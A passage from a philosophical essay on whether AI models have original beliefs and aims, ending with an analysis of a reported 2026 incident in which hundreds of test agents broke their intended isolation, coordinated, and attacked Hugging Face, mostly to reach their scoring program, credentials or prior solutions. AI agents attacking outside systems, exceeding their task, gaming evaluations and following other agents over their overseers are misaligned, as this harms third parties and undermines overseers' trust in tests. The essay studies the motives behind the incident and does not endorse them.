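The role-play argument is less convincing as an objection to all machine belief. An actor playing Hamlet still has beliefs about where the edge of the stage is, and uses them to avoid falling off. Similarly, a model playing a flat-earther might have an internal state that represents the Earth as round, and Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed standards would offer a way to test this. A role can also become so stable that calling it a role makes little difference. If further training made a model play the same helpful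 assistant in every conversation, and it booked flights and wrote programs in that role, the assistant's goals would predict what the system did. An interpretationist would then have no reason to look for other goals behind them.

### Whose aims they are

Many people accept all this and still deny that the machine itself believes or wants anything. A red octagon means "stop" only because people treat it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Human intentionality seems original, because my thirst is a desire for water whether or not anyone interprets it that way.

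In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, John Searle distinguished three ways of talking. "I am thirsty" attributes a real desire. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech. The French sentence "J'ai grand soif" does mean that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way. Searle thought that a computer's output is like the French sentence, and that saying a computer wants something is like saying a lawn is thirsty. He argued that running a program isn't enough for original intentionality, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. He still thought a machine could have original intentionality, since he regarded the brain as a machine.

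Searle also connected intentionality with consciousness. A person can want something *as* water without wanting it as H2O, and he thought that no facts about behaviour or neurons, described from outside, determine which way the person wants it. Supporters of "phenomenal intentionality", such as Terence Horgan and George Graham, argue similarly that all original intentionality comes from conscious experience. They think that having a thought about a rabbit is a different experience from having one about undetached rabbit parts, and that this difference settles which of them a speaker means, which Quine's linguist could not determine.

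If phenomenal intentionality theorists are right, a language model has original intentionality only if it is conscious, and this section's experiments don't bear on whether it is. But the theory has difficulties. Kripke's sceptic denied that any feeling could determine that Ava means plus and not quus, and it isn't obvious that a feeling could more easily determine that someone is thinking of a rabbit. The woman at the locked door also still believes that her coat is inside when she is in a dreamless sleep. The theorists have to say that this belief derives from what she would consciously think, or that it isn't strictly a belief.

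Dennett attacked the distinction itself in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987). Suppose you have yourself frozen until the twenty-fifth century and build a robot to look after your capsule. The robot has to find energy and avoid dangers you can't foresee, so you design it to form its own plans, and over the centuries it may acquire projects you would never have thought of. By Searle's standard, all its aims derive from yours. But Dennett, following the biologist Richard Dawkins, points out that natural selection shaped our ancestors as machines for preserving genes. If their origin makes the robot's aims merely derived, then ours are merely derived too.

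You had a purpose in building the robot, but natural selection has no purposes, so our aims can't be derived from selection in the way that the octagon's meaning is derived from drivers. This is a good objection to saying that our aims are derived too, but the argument against machines still fails. If a process without aims can produce them, then whether a system has aims depends on what it is like now, or what its history has made it able to do, and not on whether it had a designer.

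A better test is what would happen if people stopped interpreting the thing. Without drivers, a stop sign would be a piece of painted metal. An English sentence on a screen also owes its meaning to English speakers, whoever or whatever wrote it. But a state that guides an agent as it books a flight would still do so if nobody interpreted it, just as pointers keep a word processor's text in order. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the example of uranium to distinguish how a state came to be about something from whether it is about it. By this test, a model's aims are not derived merely because people trained it, though the meaning of its words may be.

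### The motives of the Hugging Face agents

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes about 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

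The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's "chain of thought", the text a model writes while it works on a problem. They used other AI agents to label the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the program that would score them, or get access to it | 97 |
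| To find a solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To get shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent assigned them the work, or they were dividing it up | 25 |
| To reset the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Any of the several steps behind these figures could have gone wrong. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and the investigators found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Even perfect labels would show only what the agents *wrote*. Like the woman rattling the door, an agent could have one reason and act only on another. Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

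The agents' behaviour is independent evidence, and some of it is strong. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and they kept working even after finding another way to produce the required answers. They did this because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to see how they had got the answers, and a false belief would explain a person's behaviour in the same way. Some agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is better evidence of a motive to help than any statement about helping.

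One agent that coordinated much of the work seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no connection between the company's systems and its own task. An agent that cared about the attack only as a means would do the same. The general decline in activity is harder to interpret, because many agents stopped running at about the same time, probably for an external reason. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could rerun the test, tell half the agents that only their final answer counts, and see whether fewer of those agents look for information about scoring. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model involved, so they could only study what it had already done.

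The agents' goals also don't fit neatly under "derived". Levine describes the attack as a goal supplied by another AI agent, not by a human. The labels suggest a more mixed picture, since only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while almost all mentioned the scoring program. People had given the agents the aim of passing the test, but the instructions allowed only one way of passing it, and many agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. So even if the agents got their aim from the test's designers, they didn't get this way of pursuing it from them.

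For this reasoning, the investigators needed claims about causes, such as that the agents would have lost interest if they had learned how the scoring worked, and ways of checking those claims. They neither used nor needed a physical definition of "motive". Detectives establish motives without one, just as early geneticists studied genes without a physical definition of "gene".

A definition would matter more when the usual evidence of a motive is missing. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents. Perhaps, then, they treated messages from other agents as instructions and didn't want to help their "peers" at all. Wanting to help and following instructions would both explain much of what they did. Changing the messages so that an agent learned of another's problem without being asked for help might distinguish the two. But an agent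 that reasons silently leaves no text to label, and someone looking for its motive in its internal states would first have to say which states would count as a motive.
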